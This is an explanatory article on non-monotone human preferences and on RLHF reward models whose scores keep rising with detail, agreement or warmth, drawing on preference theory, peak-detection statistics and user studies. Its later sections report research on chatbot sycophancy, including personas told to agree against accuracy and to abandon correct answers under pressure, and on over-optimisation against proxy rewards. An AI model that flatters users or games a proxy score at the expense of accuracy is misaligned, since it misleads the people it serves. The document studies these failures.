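# Non-monotone human preferences and reward models that assume more is better

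## What is a non-monotone preference, and what does a reward model do with it?

A preference is non-monotone when a person wants more of something up to a point and less of it beyond that point, as most people do with salt in soup. Such preferences matter for language models, the systems behind chatbots, because developers train them partly on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. A separate model, the reward model, turns those judgements into a score, and training pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. If people like a quality in moderation but the score keeps rising with it, training leads the language model to produce answers with more of that quality than people want.

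A home baker asks a chatbot why bread dough rises, and there are five possible answers. Level 1 is the single sentence "Yeast makes gas." Level 2 adds that the yeast feeds on sugars in the flour and that the gas is carbon dioxide. Level 3 is a full paragraph that also explains how gluten traps the gas and why dough rises faster in a warm kitchen. Level 4 is a page long and adds enzymes and the effect of salt. Level 5 is several pages long and covers the biochemistry of fermentation and the history of commercial yeast. The baker likes level 3 best, likes levels 2 and 4 about equally, and finds levels 1 and 5 of little use.

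An attribute is a property that an answer can have more or less of, such as detail, length, confidence, caution or agreement with the user. A preference is monotone in an attribute if liking always rises, or always falls, as the attribute increases. A food chemist who enjoys every added page has a monotone preference for detail. The baker's preference is single-peaked, meaning that liking is highest at one level of detail and falls as answers move away from it in either direction. Because the baker's best level lies between the least and the most detail on offer, it is also an interior optimum. A single-peaked preference can instead peak at the end of the scale, as it does for a reader in a hurry who likes the bare sentence best and each longer answer less. The range on offer also matters, because a baker who only ever saw levels 1 to 3 would choose exactly as the chemist does.

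### From comparisons to a score

Developers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its modern form is older than today's chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which clip was better. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement with no obvious formula.

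OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3 in three steps, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict which answer in each pair the contractors preferred. Finally, the researchers trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, even when the trained model was more than a hundred times smaller. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons, so the reward model's training data was noisy.

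A comparison also carries very little information. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on post-training (the stages that follow a model's initial training on text), gives a typical pair. One answer is the single word "Paris"; the other adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. The annotator picks the longer one. The dataset records only that choice, not whether the extra detail was the reason for it or whether an even longer third answer would have beaten both.

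To get from such verdicts to a score, nearly everyone uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. The Bradley-Terry model gives the chance that a person prefers A to B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance that A is preferred is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73 per cent. A gap of three points gives 95 per cent, and equal scores give an even chance. Adding ten to both scores changes nothing, because only the gap matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win.

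Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the actual choice. With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B, so the least probable choices change the scores most. Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of the same course that the reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. That number has to represent accuracy, tone, length and everything else at once. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

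### From a score to a trained model

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which draws N answers to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. This does not change the language model. Reinforcement learning does, by gradually raising the probability of high-scoring answers. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and think of it as a distribution over possible answers to each prompt.

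Both methods apply optimisation pressure by favouring higher-scoring answers than the starting model would have given. In best-of-N, the pressure grows slowly with N. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, measure the distance from the starting model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL), which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. They prove that best-of-N moves at most log N − (N − 1)/N away. This bound is 1.84 for sixteen samples and 3.17 for sixty-four. The selected answer outscores a single fresh draw at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 94 per cent for sixteen samples. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that, among methods that only sample and score, best-of-N is within a logarithmic factor of the best achievable win rate.

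In reinforcement learning, developers commonly restrain the policy with a closeness penalty. Instead of the average reward alone, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model),

where β sets the price of moving away. The best policy under this objective has a simple form, which Beirami and colleagues also give: take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by exp(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. A large β leaves the starting model almost untouched, and a small one piles the probability onto the top-scoring answers.

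Most RLHF implementations still used a penalty of this kind in 2026, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but this is changing for models that reason at length or use software tools. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that the developers of the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 dropped the penalty. This is partly because such training relies heavily on rewards that a program can check, such as a passed test, and these are much harder to over-optimise than a learned score.

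### A line and a hill

The Bradley-Terry formula is monotone in the score. If r(A) rises and r(B) stays fixed, the predicted chance of A winning always goes up. But the formula doesn't restrict how the score depends on the answer, so more detail, or more of any other attribute, need not raise the score.

Let a be the level of detail, from 1 to 5. One possible reward is r = w × a, with a fixed positive weight w. This is a linear reward feature, so the reward rises by the same amount with each level. With w = 1, the five bread answers score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The most detailed answer always scores highest, so if the chatbot learned to write a level 6 answer, the maximum would move there. Another possible reward is r = −(a − a*)², where a* is the best level. This reward peaks at a* and falls more steeply further from it. With a* = 3, the answers score −4, −1, 0, −1 and −4. A level 6 answer would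 score −9, and the maximum would stay at level 3.

The Bradley-Terry formula works equally well with either reward. Under it, level 5 beats level 3 in 88 per cent of comparisons if the reward is linear, but loses in 98 per cent if the reward is hill-shaped.

The word "monotone" can be confusing here because it also appears in a different claim about reward models. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model needs to match people's true values only up to a monotone transformation, since picking the best answer requires only the right order. Doubling every score or taking its exponential keeps that order. But no such transformation turns the line into the hill, because the line ranks level 5 above level 3, while the hill ranks level 3 higher.

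The shape of the reward is a choice only when the score is computed from features of the answer. Someone ranking 130 chatbots from 1.7 million comparisons can estimate a separate score for each chatbot directly from the data. Sun and colleagues point out that in reward modelling a given answer typically appears in a single comparison, and the model must also score answers that nobody has compared, so it has to compute the score from the text. They trace this approach to Springall, who in 1973 made the score a weighted sum of features, so that it changes in a straight line with each feature. Later statisticians allowed flexible curves, and today's reward models use neural networks.

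Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, build reward models on the psychologist Clyde Coombs's idea that each person has an ideal point and prefers whichever option lies nearer to it, which makes preference hill-shaped. They show that this fits the same S-shaped formula, with closeness to the ideal point as the score. Both linear and hill-shaped rewards had appeared in robot learning before anyone applied RLHF to chatbots. Christiano and colleagues note that Akrour and co-workers took the reward to be linear in hand-written features, whereas Wilson and co-workers took it to be the distance to an unknown target behaviour.

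Some arithmetic on the bread example shows how much hangs on the shape. Suppose the starting model tends to be terse and produces levels 1 to 5 with probabilities of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 per cent. Suppose also that the baker's liking follows the hill exactly, so that 0 is the best possible value and −4 the worst. Best-of-N then gives these averages:

| N | Level-5 answers, linear reward | Baker's liking, linear reward | Baker's liking, peaked reward |
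|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| 4 | 19% | −1.35 | −0.65 |
| 16 | 56% | −2.61 | −0.07 |
| 64 | 96% | −3.89 | 0.00 |

With four samples, even the linear reward helps, because the starting model's answers were too brief and more detail improved them. By sixteen samples, the baker is worse off than with no selection. This decline can't be detected from the reward model's scores, because the average score under the linear reward rises at every step.

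A closeness penalty reduces how far a reward shifts the model's answers but does not change the direction of the shift. Under the linear reward, each extra level of detail multiplies an answer's probability by a further exp(w/β), which is greater than one for any β. With w = 1 and β = 4, the share of level-5 answers grows from 5 to 10 per cent; with β = 1, it reaches 39 per cent. Under the peaked reward, the multiplier is below one for each level past 3.

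Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this kind of rise and fall in real language models. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised against the smaller models, using both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. The large model's score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. In their experiments, the closeness penalty acted much like stopping training early. However, they plotted quality against distance from the starting model, not against detail or any other attribute. Many kinds of reward model error could produce the same fall, so the result does not establish that anyone's preference for a particular attribute peaks.

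Blaming a chatbot's excesses on a more-is-better reward therefore requires two empirical claims. The first is that people most like an intermediate amount of agreement, detail, confidence or caution, within the range a language model can produce, and like larger amounts less. The second is that a reward model trained on those people's comparisons fails to learn this decline and keeps giving higher scores for more. Either claim could be true without the other. People's preferences might have clear peaks that a neural network learns well from enough comparisons, or a reward model might overvalue an attribute for which people's liking levels off but never declines.

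## Why would liking for an attribute rise and then fall, and how can a peak be detected?

The psychologist Clyde Coombs began work on the ideal point, or peak in a person's preference, in the late 1940s. PAL later borrowed the idea for reward models. Coombs's former student Amos Tversky describes the theory in a memoir (Tversky (1992), in *Clyde Hamilton Coombs*). It places people and options in the same space, and each person prefers the option nearer to them.

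The theory allows people to disagree, but it rules out some rankings. If three election candidates are placed on a line from left to right, a left-wing voter ranks them left, centre, right, and a moderate voter puts the centre first. No voter could put the centre last, because no point on the line is closer to both ends than to the middle. Similarly, a baker who liked the one-sentence and several-page explanations of bread dough but disliked the single paragraph would not fit the theory.

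Tversky contrasts two kinds of attribute. Everyone wants more money and less pain, but most people prefer some intermediate level of temperature, risk or political conservatism, and they differ over which level. Joseph Priestley had described this pattern for warmth in the eighteenth century.

### Good things satiate and bad things escalate

Coombs and George Avrunin explained peaks by deriving them from two principles: "good things satiate" and "bad things escalate". The first spoonful of sugar improves a cup of coffee more than the fourth does, while each spoonful adds more cloying sweetness than the one before.

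Write b(a) for the benefit of having an amount a of some attribute, and c(a) for the cost. Liking is then

u(a) = b(a) − c(a).

Liking rises while one more unit of the attribute adds more benefit than cost, and falls once the added cost is greater. The peak is where marginal benefit, b′(a), equals marginal cost, c′(a). If marginal benefit keeps shrinking and marginal cost never shrinks, there is at most one peak.

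If liking for an amount a of an attribute is u(a) = 6√a − a, the benefit is 6√a and the harm is a. The marginal benefit is 3/√a and the marginal harm is 1, so liking peaks at a = 9, where it is also 9. At a = 36 the benefit and the harm are both 36, so liking is back to zero, the same as with none of the attribute. Beyond 36 the person is worse off than with none.

The cost in this example grows at a constant rate, so satiation alone is enough to produce a peak. If the cost were a tenth as large, the peak would move from a = 9 to a = 900, which could be far beyond anything a language model would write. Liking also falls more slowly above the peak than below it. It drops from 9 to 5 when a is eight units too low, at a = 1, but only to about 7.7 when a is eight units too high, at a = 17. A mild excess can therefore be hard to notice even when the peak is real.

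Coombs and Avrunin also concluded that a single peak is inevitable if preference has one component, quite likely if it has two, and "must be contrived" if it has three or more, according to the abstract of their 1977 paper in *Publications of George Avrunin*. Part of their argument is a principle for eliminating options. For example, if only pleasure and price matter in choosing a holiday, we can eliminate every holiday for which another is both cheaper and more pleasant. The rest can be put in a single order, from cheap and dull to expensive and delightful, and liking can peak somewhere along it. If travel time also matters, the remaining holidays no longer have a single natural order along which liking can rise and fall.

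Their later book, *The Structure of Conflict* (1988), distinguishes simple from complex options in the same way. Liking usually has one peak for simple options, such as the amount of sugar in coffee or the temperature of a shower, but may have several for complex ones, such as colleges or holidays, even when they are ranked by cost.

If an experimenter changes only how confident a chatbot's answer sounds, the case is similar to the coffee example. Changing the length is more like the holiday example, because a longer answer is usually also more complete, slower to read and more likely to contain a mistake. Some readers may prefer either a one-line answer or a full tutorial to half a page. The theory gives good reason to expect a peak when one attribute varies alone, but much weaker reason when several vary together.

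### What can look like a peak

Liking can also level off without falling. This is called saturation, and it happens when more of an attribute stops helping the person but does no harm. For example, a reader may skip the surplus paragraphs of a long answer without annoyance. Saturation and a real peak look alike until the benefit runs out. Beyond that point, training on a reward that assumes more is better only adds useless words if the reader's liking levels off, but it makes answers worse if their liking falls.

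Another possibility is that the best level depends on the case. Confidence is the clearest example. Suppose a chatbot states a probability s that its answer is correct, and the true chance is p. A common way to grade such statements is to square the gap between s and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The average penalty is

(s − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when s equals p. Each question has its own peak, at its own chance of being answered correctly. Now mix equal numbers of easy questions, where the chatbot is right 95 per cent of the time, and hard ones, where it is right 55 per cent of the time. Averaged over both, the penalty is lowest at 75 per cent. A researcher who pooled the questions would find a neat peak at moderate confidence, but a chatbot trained to say "75 per cent" every time would be underconfident on the easy questions and overconfident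 on the hard ones.

How much a chatbot should agree with a user depends on whether the user is right. Let a be the level of agreement, from 0 (full disagreement) to 1 (full agreement), and suppose that agreement has value a for a user who is right and 1 − a for a user who is wrong. If users are right 80 per cent of the time, the average value is 0.2 + 0.6a. Full agreement therefore scores highest in the pooled data, even though it is the worst response in a fifth of cases. If users are right half the time, the pooled line is flat. If value instead falls with the square of the distance from the best response, and users are right 80 per cent of the time, the pooled curve peaks at 0.8. Pooling the two kinds of case can thus produce a rising line, a flat line or a peak, and none of these shapes shows when the chatbot should agree. To find that out, a researcher has to record whether the user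 was right and analyse the two kinds of case separately.

Pooling people causes a similar problem. If half of a group always wants more of an attribute, with liking 12√a, and the other half always wants less, with liking −2a, their average liking is 6√a − a, the same curve as in the earlier example. The average peaks at a = 9, although nobody in the group likes that amount best.

People can differ in how their liking changes with sweetness. Iatridi, Hayes and Yeomans (2019), in *Quantifying Sweet Taste Liker Phenotypes*, gave 148 young adults plain water and seven strengths of sugar solution, each twice, and asked them to rate their liking for each from −50 to +50. For half of them, liking peaked at an intermediate strength. Another 31.5 per cent broadly liked the solutions more as they got sweeter, and 18.5 per cent liked them less. The researchers formed these groups from the ratings, so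 some of the contrast between the groups results from the grouping method. However, ratings of nearly all the solutions were moderately to highly consistent between the two tastings, and *Effects of Sweet-Liking on Body Composition Depend on Age and Lifestyle* reports the same three patterns in a further sample of 126 people in the United States.

Older classification rules sorted people only into sweet likers and sweet dislikers. When Iatridi and colleagues applied two of these rules to their own data, one labelled 113 people as dislikers and the other labelled 108 people as likers. More than half of the people in each group had liking that peaked at a middle level of sweetness.

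Opposite tastes can also cancel out in an average. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer heterogeneity in sweet-sour preferences*, gave 172 women five drinks with the same amount of sugar and increasing amounts of citric acid. In the largest group, average liking fell from 5.56 for the least sour drink to 2.48 for the most sour, on a nine-point scale. In the next largest, it rose from 2.94 to 5.96. When the two groups are combined, average liking falls only from 4.43 to 3.98. For about a quarter of the women, liking peaked at a middle level of sourness.

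Pairwise votes combine people's preferences differently from average ratings. When everyone's preference is single-peaked along the same line, deciding each pair by majority gives a median ranking, as van Blokland-Vogelesang (1993) explains in *Unimodal Social Preference Curves in Unidimensional Unfolding*. If three readers' ideal levels of detail are 1, 3 and 5, level 3 beats both level 1 and level 5 by two votes to one, even though it is the ideal level for only one reader.

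### Detecting a peak

An experiment with two levels can't reveal a peak. On the curve 6√a − a, comparing amounts of 1 and 9 suggests that more is better, comparing 9 and 25 suggests that less is better, and comparing 4 and 16 suggests that the amount makes no difference. The last case occurs in Iatridi and colleagues' data, where the main group with a peak in the middle gave the weakest sugar solution an average liking of 1.0 and the strongest −1.5, a difference that could easily be chance. Their liking for the solution at the peak was 8.9.

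Detecting a peak therefore requires at least three levels of the attribute, with levels on both sides of the peak. Iatridi and colleagues cite an earlier study of 650 adults in which only 55 liked sugar solutions less as they got stronger. They suspect the solutions were too weak, since the strongest was not far above the level at which liking peaked in their own middle group.

The spacing of the tested levels also affects whether a peak can be detected. Kostyshak (2017), in *Non-Parametric Testing of U-Shaped Relationships*, notes that outcomes at neighbouring levels differ very little around a turning point, so tests that compare them need large samples. On the example curve, amounts of 4, 9 and 16 give liking of 8, 9 and 8, while amounts of 1, 9 and 25 give 5, 9 and 5. Detecting the one-point difference in the first set takes about sixteen times as many ratings as detecting the four-point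 difference in the second. Researchers rarely know in advance where the peak is, so five or six widely spaced levels are safer than three.

Showing people all three levels at once is also a problem, since many people choose a middle option just because it is in the middle. UCLA Anderson Review describes a video game in which children made four choices, each between a high, a middle and a low option. On average, seven-year-olds picked the middle option twice and eight-year-olds picked it 2.5 times, compared with the 1.3 times expected from random choice. Showing each person only one answer, or one pair, avoids this problem.

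The researcher should also set the level of the attribute, not just observe it, because something else that varies with the attribute may explain the pattern. Kostyshak used surveys from 98 countries to examine the finding that life satisfaction is lowest in middle age, and concluded that changes in people's satisfaction with their finances explained much of the dip. Similarly, if long answers in chat logs mostly follow difficult questions, users may rate them lower because of the questions and not the length.

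Once the data are in, the usual analysis fits a quadratic curve,

y = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x²,

and checks whether β₂ differs reliably from zero. This is a test of whether the relationship bends, not of whether it turns round. Suppose that average liking for the five levels of detail is 1, 4, 5, 5 and 5. Liking levels off and never falls. But the best-fitting quadratic peaks just before level 4 and then drops, from 5.4 at level 4 to 4.8 at level 5. A quadratic curve can't stay flat, so the steep rise at the bottom forces a fall at the top.

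Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2014), in *Thirty-somethings are Shrinking and Other U-Shaped Challenges*, proposed fitting two straight lines instead of a quadratic, one to the low values and one to the high. Researchers who had published a claim that sports teams can have too much talent ran this test on their own data and sent in the results. In basketball the second line sloped downwards (p = .026). If there were no real trend, a slope this far from zero would arise about 2.6 per cent of the time. In football the fall could easily have been chance (p = .53), although the quadratic had been significant in both sports.

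Simonsohn developed the idea into a formal test, which he explained in *Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) and published in a journal the following year as *Two Lines*. The test finds a peak only if the first line slopes upwards, the second slopes downwards, and each slope is statistically significant. The lines need not meet, because they estimate the average slope on each side rather than trace the true curve. The hard part is choosing where to split the data. Simonsohn's procedure, called Robin Hood, moves the split to strengthen the weaker line, which weakens the stronger one. In his simulations, it detected real peaks more often than the alternatives he tried. The quadratic, by contrast, could falsely indicate a peak every time on a curve such as y = log(x), which rises more and more slowly but never stops rising.

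A psychology article reported that employees are most creative when they use AI moderately, based partly on 188 employees whose supervisors rated their creativity. Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, reanalysed the data and found no reliable fall in creativity at high AI use (p = .81). On the seven-point scale of AI use, 38 per cent of the scores were below 2 and fewer than 10 per cent were 6 or higher. When Simonsohn removed the scores below 2, the quadratic curve no longer fell at the high end. The data therefore don't provide evidence of a peak, but they include too few heavy users to rule one out.

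Yair Heller found that the two-lines test gave false positives about 20 per cent of the time when the data were noisier in a flat stretch than elsewhere. Simonsohn fixed this by using standard errors that allow the noise to vary. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who passed on Heller's message, wrote in *Post-publication review succeeds again! (Two-lines edition.)* (2017) that he did not accept the test's framework of significance tests and false-positive rates. Dean Eckles commented on the same post that Simonsohn's paper supported the test with simulations and informal arguments but no proof. Kostyshak suggested in an online discussion, *Timeline for What is a strict definition of U-shaped relationship?*, that the test would also accept a curve with three turning points, though he had not checked this.

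Kostyshak instead smooths the data just enough to leave a curve with at most one turning point. If this takes an implausible amount of smoothing, the true curve probably has more than one. A curve that only rises also passes this test, so showing that there is a peak requires a second test that rules out a steady rise. Tests of this kind are unreliable when the true curve has a flat stretch, as it does under saturation, the pattern most easily confused with a peak. *Flatness-Robust Critical Bandwidth* (2025) aims to solve this problem.

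In experiments on chatbot answers, the simplest and most convincing way to show a peak is to vary one attribute over several levels while keeping the question and the facts fixed. The researcher then shows separately that people prefer a middle level to a low one and that they prefer it to a high one.

### Four measures of liking

Researchers can ask people how much they like an answer, see which of two answers they choose, track whether they keep using the chatbot, or find out whether the answer helped them later. These measures can peak at different levels of the attribute, because each reflects different benefits and drawbacks.

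Suppose the earlier curve 6√a − a describes the liking of a user who has to read everything, where a is the amount of detail. Suppose also that a contractor who compares answers for a living skims them, and so puts in only half the effort of reading. The contractor's liking is then 6√a − a/2, which peaks at a = 36, where the user gets no net value. Both curves have real peaks and the contractor's choices are honest, but training on those choices would aim for the wrong amount of detail.

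Choices between answers can also differ from ratings made one at a time. A reader who sees a single 400-word answer may not know whether it is long for its kind. If the reader sees it next to a 200-word answer, the difference is obvious, so length can affect the choice more than it would have affected a separate rating.

Redden (2015) explains in *Desire over Time* that satiation depends on how much of something a person has already had, how varied it was and how long ago they last had it. A compliment that is welcome in a first conversation may be tiresome by the fiftieth. If repetition lowers the benefit in the example from 6√a to 4√a, the peak drops from 9 to 4. Rating a single answer would not detect this change.

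The amount of an attribute that people like most at first can be higher or lower than the amount that benefits them most later. A student may enjoy warm praise for an essay but get a better mark after blunter comments. The same student may prefer a short explanation of a theorem but learn more from a long one.

The difference matters for reward models because developers train them mostly on choices. Users' ratings or later benefit may peak at some level of an attribute while the contractors' choices keep favouring more of it. A reward model whose score keeps rising with the attribute would then accurately model its training data, and the error would lie in what the developers chose to measure.

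## Is there a point at which people want less agreement and warmth from an AI?

Agreement and warmth are separate attributes, although chatbots often show both at once. Agreement is how far an answer supports the user's views, and warmth is how friendly it sounds. If a baker believes that salt makes dough rise, a chatbot can correct the mistake kindly or confirm it in a flat, formal sentence. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean agreeing with, validating or flattering a user when accuracy or sound judgement calls for something else. People may tire of flattery without tiring of agreement, so claims about each need separate evidence.

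### Four levels of sycophancy

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave the language model GPT-5.4-mini four personas, three of them through system prompts, the hidden instructions that shape how a chatbot behaves. They instructed the objective persona to put accuracy first and to hold its position unless the user gave a real reason to change it. They instructed the soft-sycophantic persona to affirm the user's view before gently raising any concern, and the hard-sycophantic persona to agree even when that made it less accurate and to back down whenever the user pushed back. The baseline persona had no added instructions.

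The researchers first measured how the personas behaved on published test questions. Each question in one set states a user's opinion about language research and offers two answers, so a model that ignored the opinion would match it about half the time. The objective persona matched it in 54.8 per cent of cases, the baseline in 71.7 per cent and the hard-sycophantic persona in 89.5 per cent. In another test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer to questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions, and the hard-sycophantic persona ended up correct on only 9 per cent of them. On ordinary exam questions without any pressure, all four personas scored between 53 and 54 per cent, so the prompts had changed how the model responded to users without changing what it could answer.

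Two hundred people then discussed three policy proposals with a chatbot, and each person had the same persona for all three. The proposals were stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. People rated the chatbot on five-point scales. The last two columns of this table give each persona's lead over the objective one, after adjusting for the topic and people's initial opinions.

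| Persona | Accepts the user's framing | Correct after pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 20% | 82% | – | – |
| Baseline | 50% | 60% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 59% | 45% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 72% | 9% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People felt least respected by the objective persona and were least satisfied with it. They also trusted it less than the baseline (3.73 versus 4.26 on average). Making the AI more sycophantic than the baseline did not reliably change any of these ratings.

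The ratings therefore saturate, rising and then leveling off rather than peaking. Satisfaction was 0.12 points lower for the hard-sycophantic persona than for the baseline, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The study could also have missed a modest real decline, because with about fifty people per persona, the margins of error on the comparisons with the objective persona were ±0.25 to 0.3 points.

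The choice of topics may also have hidden a decline. Policy proposals have no correct answer, so participants had little chance to catch the hard-sycophantic persona abandoning one. It is also unclear whether the strongest prompt felt stronger in conversation, because in a separate test on personal advice and similar messages, both sycophantic personas validated the user in 94 per cent of replies.

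The low ratings of the objective persona are also hard to interpret, because its prompt specified directness and no unnecessary praise, while the sycophantic prompts specified warmth. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they did not vary tone and agreement separately. Participants may have disliked either being contradicted or the chatbot's brisk manner.

In a second study, 198 people each wrote two emails, one about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from one of the personas. Those who worked with the objective persona added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those who worked with the soft-sycophantic one. An automated grader found no reliable difference in the quality of the final emails, but the task may have been too easy to show one, since 64 per cent of the writers described their English as advanced.

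### Choosing between affirmation and challenge

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, May 2026) comes closer to varying agreement alone. Three chatbots received the same instructions on tone and style. The sycophantic one supported the user's view, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking a side, and the challenging one questioned the user's view and made counterarguments. Five hundred people described a personal situation, talked briefly with all three, and chose the one they would most like to continue with.

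People chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. The published test statistic implies that they chose the other two about 25 and 20 per cent of the time. Those who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. They also found it easier to talk to than people who chose the challenging chatbot found theirs. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

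If most people's liking peaked at a neutral stance, most should have preferred the neutral chatbot, so this result is evidence against a peak there. It doesn't show that liking keeps rising with agreement, because the sycophantic chatbot was the most agreeable one tested, and people might most like a level between that and neutral. The minority who chose the neutral chatbot did prefer the middle of the three levels. The comparison is also less clear because language models tend to affirm users unprompted, so the researchers used a second step to remove validating phrases from the neutral chatbot's replies. This may have removed some warmth along with the agreement.

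Affirmation remained appealing with repeated use. In another part of the same research, 1,364 people were assigned to one of the three chatbots or to a group with no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it over three weeks. Users of the sycophantic version consistently found it more helpful and more understanding, and their sense of being understood grew slightly over the period. By the end, they were also a little less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral version, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale.

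Other experiments find the same preference for agreement but compare only two levels of it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. One version had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. People rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality than the other version's and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again. Those who used it were also more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship.

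But the alternative had instructions to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The experiment shows that people prefer being defended to being condemned. The results would look the same even if people liked a balanced answer most, full support slightly less, and condemnation much less.

*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) used a more balanced contrast. In the study, 1,000 people discussed a controversial topic with an assistant that argued for or against it, in an extroverted or introverted style. People rated an assistant that shared their opinion as warmer and more trustworthy, competent and persuasive. Agreement can therefore make a chatbot seem friendly, so a study that relies on users' impressions of warmth will partly measure agreement.

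### When agreement looks insincere

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied praise and agreement independently. In their experiment, 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral in tone. It also either adapted to the user's opinion or kept presenting both sides. Participants then answered questions about whether its replies seemed artificial, insincere or designed to please. Average ratings of authenticity, on a seven-point scale, were:

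| Tone | Presents both sides | Adapts to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |

Users rated a chatbot as more authentic when it either praised them or agreed with them than when it did neither, and as least authentic when it did both. Sun and Wang suggest that friendly signals accumulate until users start to suspect a motive behind them. If so, perceived authenticity peaks at some combined level of praise and agreement, and a chatbot that flatters its users can agree with them less than a reserved one can before it seems false.

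The evidence for this pattern is suggestive. The reversal was statistically significant (p = .033), but the standard error of each average is around 0.2, so neither row of the table is conclusive alone. The chatbots also differed only slightly in tone, as participants rated the complimentary one 4.97 for qualities such as friendliness and praise and the supposedly neutral one 4.81. Authenticity is also not the same as liking. People reacted with less irritation and fault-finding to the chatbot that adapted to them, whatever its tone. The evidence that trust falls along with authenticity is indirect and comes from a statistical model linking the two.

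A second experiment by Cheng and colleagues, in which 804 people read about imaginary conflicts, had a similar result. The researchers wrote each answer in both a machine-like style and the style of a close friend. Answers that supported the user's behaviour still made people more willing to return to the chatbot, but the gain was smaller in the friendly style. This difference was barely statistically significant.

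People may also want less agreement on matters of fact. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), an experiment with 100 people, some participants used a model that went along with false beliefs. They relied on it only 58 per cent of the time and said they trusted it less after the task than before, while trust rose in the comparison group. This fits the earlier point that the best amount of agreement depends on whether the user is right. Factual tasks can show users that a chatbot was wrong to agree with them, which rarely happens when they discuss a four-day week or a quarrel with a friend.

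Some users test whether a chatbot agrees too readily. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit from the second half of 2025. One user gave the chatbot deliberately weak business ideas, and it endorsed them all. Others compared its verdicts with those of rival chatbots, or posed as a different person to see whether its opinion changed. Many found the praise at the start of each answer irritating, and considered unconditional agreement the more serious problem.

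Other users wanted the affirmation, particularly people coping with trauma, mental illness or isolation. Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 9 per cent of the discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy. This is weak evidence about users in general, because they found the posts by searching for words related to flattery and agreement. The posts do show that some people notice flattery and resent it, and an average rating can hide their reaction.

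### Five levels of warmth

The evidence for a peak is much stronger for warmth than for agreement. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues made five versions of the language model Llama-3.1-70B in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction, and varied the strength of the push with a multiplier. At −1 the model was cold and formal, at 0 it behaved as usual, and at +1 it was intensely warm and sociable. A check with 297 people confirmed that warmth and sociability increased steadily with the multiplier and that the replies remained coherent.

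The main experiment assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each. They talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, some about personal matters and some about politics, and rated it from 0 to 100 after each conversation. On average, people found the warmer versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the colder ones. But ratings were highest at a multiplier of 0.5 and fell at 1. The warmer versions did not seem more helpful.

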